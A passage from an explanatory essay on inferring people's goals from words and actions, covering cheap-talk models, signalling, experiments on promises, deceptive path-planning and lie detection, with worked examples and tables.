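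| He thinks the tea is in the coffee tin | 0.59 | 0.59 | Looks inside, then tries the other tin |
| He thought the coffee had run out | 0.21 | 0.21 | Makes coffee |
| He changed his mind | 0.59 | 0.19 | Makes coffee |

Ben's housemate can combine the rows. If she allows for all of these causes, but no more than one of the 10% causes at a time, the probability that he wants tea now is 0.34. The false belief about the tins, the false belief about the coffee supply and the change of mind each account for about a quarter of the remaining probability, and slips of the hand or tongue account for the rest.

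That is little better than the 0.32 she started with, but she now knows what to look for. Suppose Ben has now seen what is in the coffee tin, and his next action is as reliable as the last one. The probability that he wants tea rises to 0.91 if he closes the tin and opens the tea tin, and falls to 0.03 if he spoons out some coffee. Either action nearly settles what he wants, but doesn't show whether he changed his mind or had thought the coffee was finished. The difference could matter tomorrow. If he asked for tea only because he thought there was no coffee, he will probably want coffee again, while a change of mind today is weaker evidence of what he usually likes.

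### How many excuses to allow

Without prior probabilities, an observer could use hidden causes to excuse any action, as with errands and unspoken conditions. If Ben spoons out the coffee, perhaps he can't tell it from loose tea. If he drinks it, perhaps he is being polite. But the probabilities of unrelated excuses multiply, so three excuses that are each 10% likely have a 1 in 1,000 chance of all being true.

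The conclusion therefore depends heavily on the priors. If the chance that Ben is wrong about the tins is 1%, the probability that he wants tea is 0.36. At 10% it is 0.59, and at 30% it is 0.81. If he is as likely to be wrong as right, his opening the coffee tin is no evidence of which drink he wants, and the probability stays at 0.90, the value based on his words alone.

False beliefs are easier to test for than temptation, because they depend on what a person has had the chance to see. Alice's temptation could last through any number of lunches, but Ben's false belief about the tin should end when he looks inside. His housemate may also have evidence about his belief that is independent of the conflict. A false belief is quite likely if she rearranged the cupboard while he was away, but unlikely if he filled the tins himself this morning.

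A designer can't take these priors from the experiments. In the maze study, the switching rate that best matched people's judgements was 0.25 per step when they judged goals as the figure moved and 0.65 when they judged them afterwards, although the paths came from the same set. The instructions differed, and the second group read that scientists weren't sure how the figures, supposedly aliens, decided where to go. Alanqary and colleagues found that an action error rate of 5% fitted best in both of their tasks, but that was the lowest rate they tried, and they had scripted the mistakes themselves. These numbers describe what observers assume about animated figures. To learn how often people like Ben change their minds or look in the wrong tin, a designer would have to follow real requests until each person had a drink they were content with.

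## Free talk and costly action as evidence

The odds for Alice's lunches and Ben's tins were assumptions. An observer can estimate such odds by asking what someone with a different goal would have given up to act the same way.

Suppose an online shop wants to know whether Dana plans to take up running. She might click on a picture of running shoes, or she might buy them. For someone with no plans to run, buying the shoes is 3 units worse than not buying them, and clicking is 0.1 units worse than scrolling past. With β = 1 and two options, the probability that such a person does it anyway is:

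P(act | rival goal) = 1 / (1 + e^cost)

This gives 4.7% for the purchase and 47.5% for the click. If someone who plans to run gains as much from each act as someone who doesn't would lose, the purchase favours a plan to run by 20 to 1 and the click by only 1.1 to 1. Thirty independent clicks would be as strong evidence as one purchase, but people who click out of boredom tend to do it repeatedly, so their clicks aren't independent.

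The purchase is strong evidence mostly because few non-runners would make it. If buying the shoes were only 0.1 units better than not buying them for a keen runner, the purchase would still favour running by 11 to 1. Even if every runner clicked, the click would favour running by only 2.1 to 1, because nearly half of the non-runners click too.

The price alone is therefore weak evidence. Everyone in Alice's canteen pays for lunch, so paying doesn't show whether she prefers toast or cake. A rich customer may barely notice the cost of the shoes. Dana may also be buying them for her brother, in which case the purchase serves her goal even if she never runs.

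### Paying to be believed

The economist Michael Spence developed a similar idea in the 1970s to explain how people show employers their ability. *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) describes a firm, Rayco, with a demanding job and an undemanding one. Rayco thinks Sally is equally likely to have high or low ability. The demanding job is worth 2 to her either way, while the undemanding one is worth 0 if her ability is high and 1 if it is low. Sally will therefore claim high ability whether or not she has it, so Rayco learns nothing from the claim.

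Now suppose Rayco gives the demanding job to anyone with a certain qualification, which takes 1.5 units of effort to get. Sally ends up with 0.5 if she gets it. Without it, she would end up with 0 if her ability is high and 1 if it is low, so she gets it only if her ability is high. Any amount of effort between 1 and 2 would separate the two cases. In Spence's own version, they separate because abler people need less effort to get the qualification.

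This argument holds only if people seldom make mistakes. With β = 1, Sally would get the qualification 62% of the time if her ability were high and 38% of the time if it were low, so seeing the qualification would raise Rayco's confidence in her from 50% to 62%. In Farrell and Rabin's example, Rayco gains 1 from putting an able person in the demanding job and 3 from putting a less able one in the other job, so it would need to be at least 75% sure that Sally's ability is high before giving her the demanding job. With β = 10, she would be about 150 times as likely to get the qualification if her ability were high than if it were low.

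Sally gets the qualification to be believed, whereas Dana may not know that anyone draws conclusions from her shopping. If people learn that an observer judges them by what they buy, their purchases become weaker evidence. For example, if a non-runner gains 2.5 units from looking sporty, buying the shoes is only 0.5 units worse than not buying them, and the chance that the non-runner buys them rises from 4.7% to 38%.

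### When free talk is believable

Economists call messages cheap talk if sending them takes nothing from the speaker and binds nobody. Farrell and Rabin argue that such messages can still be evidence, even though anyone could send them, because listeners act on them and so affect what speakers get.

In another version of their example, Sally would enjoy the demanding job if her ability were high and be overwhelmed by it if her ability were low. A lie would put her in the wrong job, so she can tell Rayco the truth and Rayco can believe her. Farrell and Rabin call a message self-signalling if the speaker wants the listener to believe it when it is true, and only then.

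A listener can still make such a message useless by ignoring it. If Rayco ignores Sally's words, she has no reason to make them match her ability, so Rayco is right to ignore them. This is an equilibrium, because neither side can do better by changing its behaviour alone. Wolitzky (2024) notes in *Lecture 4* that every cheap-talk game has an equilibrium like this, called a babbling equilibrium. Farrell and Rabin think babbling would be an absurd outcome here, since Sally and Rayco share a language and she has no reason to lie.

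### How much a slightly biased speaker can convey

Some speakers fall between these extremes and want the listener to believe something close to the truth. Crawford and Sobel showed in *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982) that such a speaker can convey only a rough version of what they know.

Suppose a tenant reports a fault to a landlord. The urgency of the fault, m, is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 1, and only the tenant knows it. The landlord chooses a priority, y, and wants it to match the urgency. The tenant wants a priority that is higher by b:

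landlord's loss = (y − m)²

tenant's loss = (y − m − b)²

When b is 1/20, the tenant would add 0.05 if the landlord took the tenant's numbers at face value. If the landlord subtracted 0.05 to correct for this, the tenant would add 0.10, and so on, so no exact number can be credible. A range can still be credible, because the tenant may find that claiming the next range up would exaggerate by more than the tenant wants.

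A landlord who knows only the range will choose its midpoint. At the boundary between two ranges, the tenant must be equally happy with either midpoint, so the tenant's preferred priority lies halfway between them. If aᵢ is the boundary:

aᵢ + b = ½ × [(aᵢ₋₁ + aᵢ)/2 + (aᵢ + aᵢ₊₁)/2]

which rearranges to:

aᵢ₊₁ − aᵢ = (aᵢ − aᵢ₋₁) + 4b

Each range is therefore 4b, or 0.2 here, wider than the one below it. With N ranges, the extra widths total 2N(N − 1)b and must fit within a scale of length 1. The total is 0.6 for three ranges and 1.2 for four, so the speaker can send at most three distinguishable messages. With three ranges, the remaining 0.4 is divided equally among them.

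| Message | Urgency | Priority the landlord gives |
|---|---|---|
| "Low" | 0 to 0.133 | 0.067 |
| "Middle" | 0.133 to 0.467 | 0.300 |
| "High" | 0.467 to 1 | 0.733 |

A tenant whose fault has an urgency of 0.10 wants a priority of 0.15. Saying "low" gets a priority 0.083 away from that, and saying "middle" gets one 0.15 away, so the tenant truthfully says "low".

Three words are worth a good deal. Jiang (2025), in *Module 4*, gives a formula for the variance that remains after the message:

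remaining variance = 1/(12N²) + b²(N² − 1)/3

With three messages, the variance left in the landlord's estimate is 0.016, compared with 0.083 if the tenant says nothing, so the message removes 81% of the landlord's uncertainty. Both the tenant and the landlord do better with three messages than with two or none. As the bias b grows, the tenant has fewer credible messages to choose from, and once b reaches 1/4 the tenant can't convey anything.

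The word "low" narrows down the urgency four times as well as "high" does, because the tenant is biased towards claiming high urgency and "low" goes against that bias. For a similar reason, Alice's admission that she wanted cake was stronger evidence than her claim to want toast.

A speaker can sometimes be informative even when they want the same response whatever the truth is. Wolitzky describes a seller with two products who only wants to make a sale. The seller can't credibly say that both are excellent, but can credibly say which is better, because they would gain nothing by naming the worse one. In the example, this raises the chance of a sale from one half to two thirds. Wolitzky cautions that it isn't clear whether this result would hold if the seller also had small private preferences about which product to sell.

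### Announcing a plan

When people state an intention, the listener also has to ask whether they would go through with it. Farrell and Rabin call an announcement self-committing if the speaker would want to carry it out once the listener believed it. Suppose Susan and Roberto want to eat together, and she tells him she is going to a particular restaurant. Her announcement is self-committing because if he believes her, he will go there, so she will want to go too. It is also self-signalling, because she would have no reason to name that restaurant if she were going somewhere else.

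An announcement can be self-committing without being self-signalling. Aumann (1990) bases an objection on this in *Nash equilibria are not self-enforcing*. Farrell and Rabin explain it with two hunters, Artemis and Calliope. Each gets 9 if both hunt stag and 7 if both hunt rabbits. If only one hunts stag, she gets 0 and the rabbit hunter gets 8.

Artemis tells Calliope that she will hunt stag. If she expects Calliope to believe her, hunting stag is her best choice. But if she plans to hunt rabbits, she still wants Calliope to hunt stag, because Artemis then gets 8 instead of 7. Artemis would therefore make the same announcement whether or not she meant it, and Aumann concludes that Calliope should learn nothing from it. Hunting stag is Calliope's better choice only if she is more than 87.5% sure that Artemis will do the same, so she may well hunt rabbits instead.

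Farrell and Rabin accept that Aumann's argument has merit but suspect that talk would still help the hunters. Later experiments gave Aumann some support, since agreements were more fragile when players wanted their partner to make a particular choice, whatever they themselves planned to do.

### What players did when words and past actions disagreed

In *Do Actions Speak Louder Than Words?*, a draft of their 2002 paper, Duffy and Feltovich (2000) compared messages with past actions in three games. In each, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect.

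| Game | Both cooperate | Both defect | Only one cooperates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stag Hunt | 70 each | 55 each | Cooperator 10, defector 55 |
| Chicken | 70 each | 40 each | Cooperator 50, defector 80 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 70 each | 40 each | Cooperator 10, defector 80 |

Participants, mostly students, played in 13 sessions of 20 people. They played ten rounds of each game, changing partners every round, and each point gave them a 1% chance of winning a dollar. In some sessions, from the second round on, one player in each pair sent a message about what they intended to do. In others, one player saw what their partner had done in the previous round with somebody else. A control group had neither the messages nor the information about past actions.

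In this Stag Hunt, a defector gets 55 whatever the partner does and so gains nothing by lying. Aumann's objection therefore doesn't apply here, though it does apply to the version with Artemis and Calliope. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, every player would like to seem cooperative and then defect, so promises to cooperate should be worthless. Promises in Chicken should be more credible than in the Prisoner's Dilemma but less credible than in this Stag Hunt.

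In *Words, Deeds, and Lies* (2006), Duffy and Feltovich then ran 12 more sessions of 20 people in which the receiver saw both the sender's message and the sender's previous action. In six of these sessions, receivers could also see the sender's previous message from the third round on. The table gives the share of cases in which each kind of evidence matched what the sender did next. For the later experiment, it covers only the six sessions without the previous message.

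| Game | Message, shown alone | Past action, shown alone | Message, both shown | Past action, both shown | Past action, when the two disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stag Hunt | 89% | 80% | 89% | 89% | 49% |
| Chicken | 54% | 67% | 73% | 68% | 44% |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 63% | 72% | 56% | 73% | 67% |

The last column follows from the frequencies Duffy and Feltovich report. Each game has only two options, so when a player's words and past actions predict different choices, exactly one prediction is right. Past actions were clearly the better guide in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where people had most to gain from an empty promise. In the other two games, words predicted choices about as well as past actions or slightly better.

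Past actions predicted behaviour here mostly because players tended to repeat themselves, not because the actions were costly signals. In the control group, players who had cooperated in one round of the Prisoner's Dilemma cooperated 37% of the time in the next, compared with 16% for those who had defected, even though no partner could see their earlier choices. The players were also more honest than the theory predicts. In the first experiment, they kept about half of their promises to cooperate, even in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

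To study disagreements between players' words and their previous actions, Duffy and Feltovich compared people who promised to cooperate after defecting with people who said they would defect after cooperating. After adjusting for differences between players and rounds, they found that the first group cooperated more in all three games, and concluded that senders' words spoke louder than their actions. That comparison doesn't show whether an observer should believe the words or the actions in a typical disagreement. In the Prisoner's Dilemma sessions that also showed the previous message, 146 of 172 disagreements were promises from people who had just defected, and the senders broke 125 of those promises.

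Receivers seemed unsure what to do with conflicting evidence. They gave more weight to the message in Stag Hunt but showed no clear preference in the other two games. In the same Prisoner's Dilemma sessions, they cooperated about 27% of the time whichever way the message and the action disagreed. In Stag Hunt and the Prisoner's Dilemma, results were about as poor with conflicting evidence as with none.

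A player's previous message helped explain which promises were kept. Among players who had just defected in the Prisoner's Dilemma and now promised to cooperate, 8% kept the promise if they had also promised to cooperate the previous time, compared with 26% if they had announced the defection. In Stag Hunt, the corresponding figures were 1 of 18 and 12 of 16. An observer who recorded only actions would treat both groups alike. But keeping one promise doesn't guarantee that a player will keep the next, because players can exploit the trust they have earned. Prisoner's Dilemma players who had kept their previous promise to cooperate, and now made it again, cooperated about 85% of the time in earlier rounds but 70% in the final round.

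Other experiments found that the value of talk depended on the speaker's interests. Duffy and Feltovich describe one by Çelen, Kariv and Schotter in which senders earned money when receivers guessed correctly. Messages raised earnings much more than seeing past actions did, and adding past actions to messages made little difference. Bracht and Feltovich studied a trust game, in which an investor relies on another player to share the proceeds. Seeing that player's previous decision raised cooperation substantially, while messages had little effect.

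### Requests to an assistant

A person who asks an assistant for lunch usually has no reason to lie, like Sally in the case where she had none, because a false request would get them the wrong lunch. If Alice wants toast but asks for cake, she gets cake. Suppose the wrong lunch is 3 units worse for her and the assistant always brings what she names. With β = 1, her request then favours the lunch she names by 20 to 1, the same ratio as for the purchase of running shoes, even though asking is free.

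This holds only if the assistant acts on what she says. If it brings the lunch she names 60% of the time and the other one 40% of the time, a false request leaves her only 0.6 units worse off on average, and her words favour the lunch she names by 1.8 to 1. If it ignores her, her words carry no information. An assistant that distrusts requests can therefore make them less trustworthy, much as Rayco could make Sally's words useless by not listening. The same reasoning suggests giving a request more weight than a remark the assistant overhears, because a false remark may not leave the speaker any worse off.

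Talk becomes less reliable when the speaker wants to look good. Suppose Alice's friends can hear her order, and asking for toast earns her 3 units of approval. If she wants cake, the approval exactly makes up for getting toast instead, so she asks for toast half the time. If she wants toast, she asks for it almost always. Her request for toast now favours toast by only 2 to 1, while a request for cake would favour cake by about 200 to 1. If she were only chatting, with no lunch to follow, her remark would be no evidence of what she wants.

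A user's claim is also weak evidence when making it could get them help that the assistant would otherwise refuse. Suppose someone asks how to open a particular model of lock and adds that it is on their own front door. A burglar would say the same, so the claim of ownership is almost no evidence. But an owner and a burglar would both want instructions for the right lock, so the assistant can reasonably believe the user about the model.

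To learn whether a caller owns the house, a locksmith needs evidence that is harder for a burglar to provide than for an owner. The locksmith might ask for identification with the address on it, which an owner can usually find easily.

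## Recognising goals when the actor or speaker is deceiving

A burglar who expects a locksmith to ask for identification may bring a forged card. Most of the models described so far treat actions as a by-product of pursuing a goal, but a deceiver chooses actions partly for their effect on whoever is watching. Researchers have studied such deception most closely in movement, where an observer tries to work out where someone is going.

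### Comparing the cost of reaching each goal

In *Probabilistic Plan Recognition Using Off-the-Shelf Classical Planners* (2010), Ramírez and Geffner infer goals by comparing, for each possible goal, the lowest cost of a plan that includes all the observed actions with the lowest cost of a plan that leaves out at least one. Ordinary planning software can calculate both costs.

cost difference = cheapest plan with the observed actions − cheapest plan that leaves some out

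P(observed actions | goal) = 1 / (1 + exp(β × cost difference))

Suppose a convoy sets off through a city with a regular street grid. The observer knows it is going to one of two hotels, both eight blocks north of the start. One is also three blocks west and the other three blocks east, so each is 11 blocks away. The convoy first drives three blocks west.

| | West hotel | East hotel |
|---|---|---|
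| Cheapest route with those three blocks | 11 | 17 |
| Cheapest route that leaves some out | 11 | 11 |
| Cost difference | 0 | 6 |
| Likelihood at β = 1 | 0.5 | 0.002 |

If the hotels were equally likely at the start, the probability of the west hotel is now 99.5%.

The formula's result also depends on how easily the convoy could have done something else. Suppose there were a third hotel eight blocks due north, and the convoy drove one block north. That block is on a shortest route to all three hotels, but avoiding it would add two blocks to the trip to the third hotel and none to the trips to the other two. The third hotel therefore gets 47% and the others 27% each.

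Ramírez and Geffner tested the method on six kinds of problem, including stacking lettered blocks and delivering packages. When the method calculated plan costs exactly and half of the actions were visible, the true goal was always among those it rated most likely. But none of the simulated actors was trying to mislead anyone.

### Leading the observer to the wrong goal

Suppose the convoy is really going to the east hotel. It can drive to the west hotel first, pass it and turn east, for a total of 17 blocks. When it is two blocks past the west hotel, the formula still gives that hotel a probability of 88%.

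A person would have noticed that the convoy didn't stop, but this barely affects the formula's result, which depends almost entirely on where the convoy is now. *Cost-Based Goal Recognition in Navigational Domains* (Masters and Sardina, 2019) shows that a simpler formula gives the same result in less than half the time under all but one set of conditions. The version used for path-planning takes the cost of reaching the goal from the current position and subtracts the cost of reaching it from the start, ignoring the route in between.

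In *Deceptive Path-Planning* (2017), Masters and Sardina use this kind of goal recognition in reverse to find routes that mislead the observer. In their example, a convoy takes an important person to one of five places while an assassin's controller watches, so the deceiver may have good reasons. They call a step deceptive if some other goal is at least as probable as the real one. A deceiver can achieve this by showing a false goal, which makes another goal more probable than the real one, or by hiding the real goal among equally probable ones.

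Driving to the west hotel first shows a false goal, but adds six blocks to the trip. The convoy can instead hide its real goal by driving eight blocks straight north and then turning east. An observer would give each hotel a 50% chance until the turn, and the trip would be 11 blocks, the shortest possible.

It can't last for the whole trip, however. The last deceptive point is the last place on a path where the real goal isn't yet the most probable. To find how close to the real goal this can be, Masters and Sardina look for the place between the real and false goals where both have the same cost difference. Let *a* be the cost from the start to the real goal, *b* the cost from the start to the false one, and *c* the cost between the two goals. If the tipping point is a distance *r* from the real goal, then:

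r − a = (c − r) − b

r = (c + a − b) / 2

For the convoy, r = (6 + 11 − 11) / 2 = 3. Once it is less than three blocks from the east hotel, that hotel is the more probable destination, whatever route the convoy took. With several false goals, the smallest *r* applies. Masters and Sardina measure the extent of a deception by how much closer the traveller has come to the real goal, here 8 of the 11 blocks. If they counted steps instead, a convoy could seem more deceptive just by driving in circles.

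They tested four strategies on 50 problems, each with three false goals, using maps from computer games. The table compares the strategies with the shortest path. Its last two columns show how many paths were deceptive halfway to the point where deception becomes impossible, and how many were deceptive just before that point.

| Strategy | Average cost | Deceptive halfway | Deceptive just before the limit |
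|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest path | 215.9 | 40% | 12% |
| Go to a false goal first | 375.2 | 100% | 100% |
| Go straight to the last deceptive point | 245.2 | 76% | 74% |
| The same, leaning towards the false goal | 245.6 | 72% | 70% |
| Find the cheapest path with no revealing steps | 248.7 | 100% | 100% |

A path that did not reveal the real goal before the limit was only 15% longer than the shortest one. Even the shortest paths were often ambiguous at the halfway point, so ambiguity alone is poor evidence of an intent to deceive.

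The observer in these tests was the same formula that the paths were designed to beat. Masters and Sardina acknowledge that they assume a naive observer who doesn't expect deception. An observer who did expect it might be suspicious of a convoy that drove straight up the central street. Each hotel has 165 shortest routes, and only one of them stays on that street for all eight blocks. If honest drivers picked among these routes at random, and 1% of convoys were trying to hide their destination this way, seeing a convoy stay on the street for all eight blocks would raise the probability of deception from 1% to about 60%. But if honest drivers preferred to turn only once, half of them would take that street anyway, and the probability would rise only to 2%. Either way, the observer wouldn't learn which hotel the convoy was heading for.

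### Lowering confidence when behaviour is inefficient

Some deceivers wander about instead. This should make an observer less sure of their goal, but the cost-difference formula can produce a more confident prediction. Masters and Sardina (2019), in *Goal Recognition for Rational and Irrational Agents*, prove that this happens whenever a detour adds the same cost for every goal and one goal was already rated most likely.

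For example, after the convoy has driven one block west, the cost differences are 0 for the west hotel and 2 for the east one, and the west hotel has a probability of 81%. If the convoy then circles a block and returns to the same place, the differences rise to 4 and 6, and the west hotel's probability rises to 88%, even though circling the block is no evidence for west over east. The increase comes from the "1 +" in the formula's denominator, which reduces the leading goal's likelihood when the cost differences are small but has little effect when they are large.

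Masters and Sardina remove the "1 +" and let β fall as behaviour becomes less efficient:

efficiency = highest value, over all goals, of (cheapest plan) / (cheapest plan with the observed actions)

P(goal | observed actions) ∝ exp(−efficiency^γ × cost difference)

The efficiency is 1 if the actions fit an optimal plan for at least one goal. The designer chooses γ, which sets how quickly confidence falls. With γ = 2, the two formulas give very different results for the circling convoy.

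| What the convoy has done | West hotel, original formula | West hotel, adjusted formula |
|---|---|---|
| One block west | 81% | 88% |
| Then circled a block once | 88% | 75% |
| Circled twice | 88% | 66% |
| Circled five times | 88% | 56% |

Their own tests used three paths on a grid with three possible goals. The first path looped at its starting point, and both formulas assigned the goals equal probabilities. The second headed efficiently for one goal and then looped. The adjusted formula assigned that goal a probability of 98% on the first visit to the looping point, 58% on the second and 34% on the tenth, when all three goals were almost equally likely. The third path zigzagged. The original formula assigned 98% to one goal and later more than 99% to another, while the adjusted formula assigned them 63% and 60%.

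These are worked examples rather than tests on real people. One of the accompanying theorems is also too strong. By that theorem, the gap between two goals' probabilities shrinks whenever the observed path is less efficient for every goal. But driving one block south and then three west is less efficient for both hotels than driving straight north, and the adjusted formula gives the west hotel 99% after the drive south and west and 50% after the drive north. The leading goal's probability does fall when the path is less efficient by the same amount for every goal, as with a loop.

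The adjusted formula also always ranks the goals in the same order as the original, so it can make an observer less sure of the wrong goal but can't identify the right one. And it responds only to inefficiency, while a convoy that drives straight north is efficient. The three blocks west are also a perfectly efficient start to a trip to the west hotel, so the formula gives that hotel a probability of 99.8%, slightly higher than before.

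Low efficiency doesn't prove deception, since honest people also make planning mistakes. Masters and Sardina suggest using very low confidence to flag possible deceit, but they also list drunkenness and unexpected costs as explanations. The reverse mistake is also possible. *(Ir)rationality in AI* (2023) warns that agents that seem irrational may be rational and deceptive.

### Giving lies a likelihood

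*Planning for Attacker Entrapment in Adversarial Settings* (2023) compares movement that shows a false goal to telling a lie, and movement that hides the real goal to a lie of omission.

An observer can allow for lies by asking how likely a speaker is to make a statement when it is false. Suppose the convoy's driver names the west hotel. If drivers lie 10% of the time, the statement favours the west hotel by 9 to 1. If they lie half the time, it is no evidence either way, and if they lie 80% of the time, it favours the east hotel by 4 to 1.

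Working out the truth from a lie is harder when there are more possibilities. If there are five destinations and a liar names one of the four false ones at random, a driver who lies 80% of the time has a 20% chance of naming each place, wherever they are going. The statement is then useless, and it counts against the named place only if drivers lie more than 80% of the time.

Real liars choose their lies deliberately. *Designing and detecting lies by reasoning about other agents* (Oey, Schachner and Vul, 2022) models a speaker who wants a lie to be both profitable and believable, and a listener who knows this. In the paper's game, the speaker draws ten marbles from a box of red and blue ones and reports how many are red. The listener can see the box but not the draw, and either accepts the report or rejects it as a lie.

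In one version, if the receiver accepts the report, the sender gets a point for each red marble reported and the receiver gets a point for each of the rest. If the receiver catches a lie, the sender loses five points and the receiver gains five. If the receiver rejects a true report, both score as if the receiver had accepted it, but five points are then deducted from the receiver's score.

The receiver's decision depends on what a sender would say after each possible draw:

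value of rejecting a report = sum over draws of P(draw) × P(report | draw) × receiver's payoff

The sender's decision depends on how the receiver is likely to respond:

value of sending a report = sum over responses of P(response | report) × sender's payoff

Suppose senders tell the truth in 70% of rounds and falsely report nine in 3%. If half the marbles in the box are red, a true nine is so rare that 81% of reported nines are lies. If 80% of the marbles are red, only 14% are lies. The players were trying to win by as many points as possible, so the receiver should reject a nine when the chance of a lie is above 22%. That means rejecting it with the first box and accepting it with the second, even though the senders are equally dishonest.

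Oey and colleagues had 212 students play 100 rounds each, alternating between the two roles, against a computer they believed was a person. When senders earned points for red, the odds of a false report fell by about 24% with each extra red marble they had drawn, so the odds were about three times as high after a draw of three as after a draw of seven. A report of nine can therefore be stronger evidence for a draw of three than for a draw of seven, even though nine is closer to seven.

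The students also adjusted their lies to the proportion of red marbles in the box. When they drew five red marbles, their false reports averaged 4.8 if 20% of the marbles in the box were red, 5.5 if half were, and 6.3 if 80% were. The 4.8 average is below the true number, and someone paid for red marbles would be unlikely to under-report them on purpose. Oey and colleagues counted every false report as a lie, so the average probably includes some mistakes.

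Receivers considered the sender's motives. When half the marbles in the box were red, receivers were most likely to accept a report of about 3.6 red marbles if the sender earned points for red, and 6.6 if the sender earned points for blue. A receiver who ignored motives would have found a report of five the most believable. As with Alice's claims about her lunch, a single reliability weight can't capture this effect of motive.

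In a second experiment with 258 students, the sender could see the whole box but the receiver could see only part. Senders' lies matched the mix of colours visible to the receiver much more closely than they matched the true mix. Senders also lied more often when the receiver had reason to expect a lot of red. Knowing what a listener believes can therefore help a liar choose what to say.

The game made lying normal and had low stakes, so its rates of lying don't apply to ordinary requests. But it shows that people can judge lies by their content. Oey and colleagues contrast this with the usual finding that people detect lies only about 54% of the time, which comes largely from research on cues such as facial expressions and pauses.

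### Scenes with both speech and action

MuMA-ToM, the benchmark by Shi and colleagues that includes Jessica's misleading directions to Kevin, tests whether a system can make such inferences when people both speak and act. It has 225 scenes and 300 questions on each of three topics: what a person believes, whether they are helping or hindering someone, and what they think the other person wants.

In one scene, John asks where the beer is, Mary says it is on the coffee table, and he finds it there. She may have been helping him, or she may have been trying to mislead him but was wrong about where the beer was, and so told the truth by accident. An observer who only checks whether a statement was true would miss the second possibility.

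Shi and colleagues also built LIMP, a system that multiplies the likelihoods of words and actions as the joint models do. But its hypotheses cover more than a goal, since each one includes the person's belief, whether they want to help or hinder, and what they think the other person wants. A false statement can therefore be likely under some hypotheses. If someone has just put a potato in the fridge and wants to hinder a person looking for it, they are unlikely to say it is in the fridge.

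The researchers compared LIMP with several general models and with 18 people, who answered a sample of 90 questions. Each question had three options, so guessing would score about 33%.

| | Beliefs | Helping or hindering | Beliefs about the other's goal | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 98.9% | 94.4% | 87.1% | 93.5% |
| LIMP | 93.4% | 67.7% | 68.7% | 76.6% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, the best general model | 78.9% | 43.9% | 46.9% | 56.4% |

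General models had the most trouble with people who meant to hinder, and often failed to tell deliberate hindering from a failed attempt to help. Poor vision was only part of the problem, because GPT-4o scored 53.2% even when the researchers gave it the correct actions. LIMP, which used GPT-4o to estimate its likelihoods, did much better. Shi and colleagues explain that a language model can produce a lie to fit a motive more easily than it can recognise the motive behind a lie.

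These general models date from 2024, and stronger ones have replaced them. In an experiment in the *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), GPT-5 almost perfectly predicted where someone with a false belief would look for an object, while GPT-4o was erratic. Longer reasoning does not always produce such gains. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) reports that reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 generally did no better than comparable non-reasoning models on broader tests of this kind. Neither result shows how well current models recognise someone who is deliberately misleading them.

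LIMP considers only the kinds of motives and beliefs its designers chose in advance. In *AutoToM*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2025) instead have a language model propose what to include, such as a goal or a belief, and then add more if this improves a score. The score rises as the answer becomes more certain and falls with each addition. They report better results than earlier methods on several benchmarks, but certainty is a risky guide when someone may be deceiving. After the convoy has gone three blocks west, a simple model already gives the wrong hotel a probability of 99.5%. Adding a motive to deceive could hardly make the answer more certain, so the method would be unlikely to consider one unless it was in the first proposal.

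### Why no fixed ranking is safe

AI developers have met users whose stated purpose did not match the steps they requested. An observer who responds to such cases by always trusting actions over words can still be deceived. A deceiver who knows this rule can act misleadingly while telling the truth, and the observer will dismiss what they say.

Suppose the convoy can plant only one false clue, either by lying about the hotel or by taking the route past the west hotel. The convoy would drive up to 10 extra blocks to mislead the observer. The lie adds no driving, and the detour adds 6 blocks. Whichever clue is false, the driver's words and the route point to different hotels.

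| What the observer trusts when they conflict | Gain from lying | Gain from a false route |
|---|---|---|
| Always the words | 10 | −6 |
| Always the route | 0 | 4 |
| The words one time in five, otherwise the route | 2 | 2 |

If the observer always trusts the convoy's words, or always trusts its route, the convoy can falsify whichever one the observer trusts. The observer can guarantee the lowest limit on the convoy's gain by trusting the words one time in five and the route otherwise. If the detour added more than 10 blocks, the observer could safely trust the route every time, because the convoy would never benefit from faking it.

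The convoy could also mislead with both words and actions. If the driver says "the west hotel" and the convoy sets off west, it gains 4 blocks and its words and actions don't conflict. A careful deceiver would often prefer this, so agreement between the two doesn't rule out deception.

The observer expects a trick, the deceiver expects the observer to expect it, and so on, in principle forever. Oey and colleagues note that when two people have opposed aims, this reasoning may cycle without settling. Their model avoids this by having each player assume that the other reasons only a limited number of steps ahead, with some players going further than others. In earlier experiments with other games, people reasoned about 1.5 steps ahead on average. The marble game shows that people think about each other's strategies, but it does not show exactly how many steps they take.

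An observer can also learn from repeated encounters with the same deceiver. According to *Repeated Deceptive Path Planning against Learnable Observer* (2026), earlier research on deceptive paths covered only single encounters. Deception took little effort in the game-map tests, but it may therefore take more against an observer who remembers earlier deceptions.

### What limits a deceiver

Effort or expense limits deception only when a false action requires more of it than a true one, as with the acts in the previous section that few people with a different goal would take on. This makes it harder to fake a goal than to hide a real one. The detour past the west hotel adds six blocks, but the ambiguous route north adds no distance. An observer should therefore be more willing to rule out a pretence that requires much extra effort or expense than to assume that someone whose actions are ambiguous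 has nothing to hide.

More time also helps the observer. The convoy has to end up at the east hotel, so an observer who can wait until the last three blocks will identify the destination correctly. A guard who has to choose a hotel earlier can't use that evidence. Keeping up a pretence also takes more effort the longer it lasts. Making the six-block detour every day for a month would take 180 blocks of driving, which is worthwhile only if the eventual gain outweighs that effort. Some gains are large enough, and the Prisoner's Dilemma players who had kept their promises still cooperated less in the final round, when they had no further use for trust.

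Independent checks work even when lying is free. If an observer checks a share *p* of statements and always detects the lies among them, a lie pays only if:

(1 − p) × gain from being believed > p × loss from being caught

If a speaker would lose more than nine times as much by being caught as they would gain from a successful lie, checking one statement in ten is enough to make liars lose on average. But this works only if the observer can impose that loss, and a speaker who doesn't expect to deal with the observer again may not care about losing their trust.

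A check is also more useful if the deceiver can't plan around it. Senders in the marble game fitted their lies to what they knew the receiver could see. Tan, Jara-Ettinger and Berke propose in *Reasoning about knowledge in lie production* that liars also consider what a listener might know privately. For example, the observer of the convoy could find out which hotel has cleared its entrance for an important guest, which would settle the question unless the organisers had thought to clear both.

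## How well people know and can describe what they want

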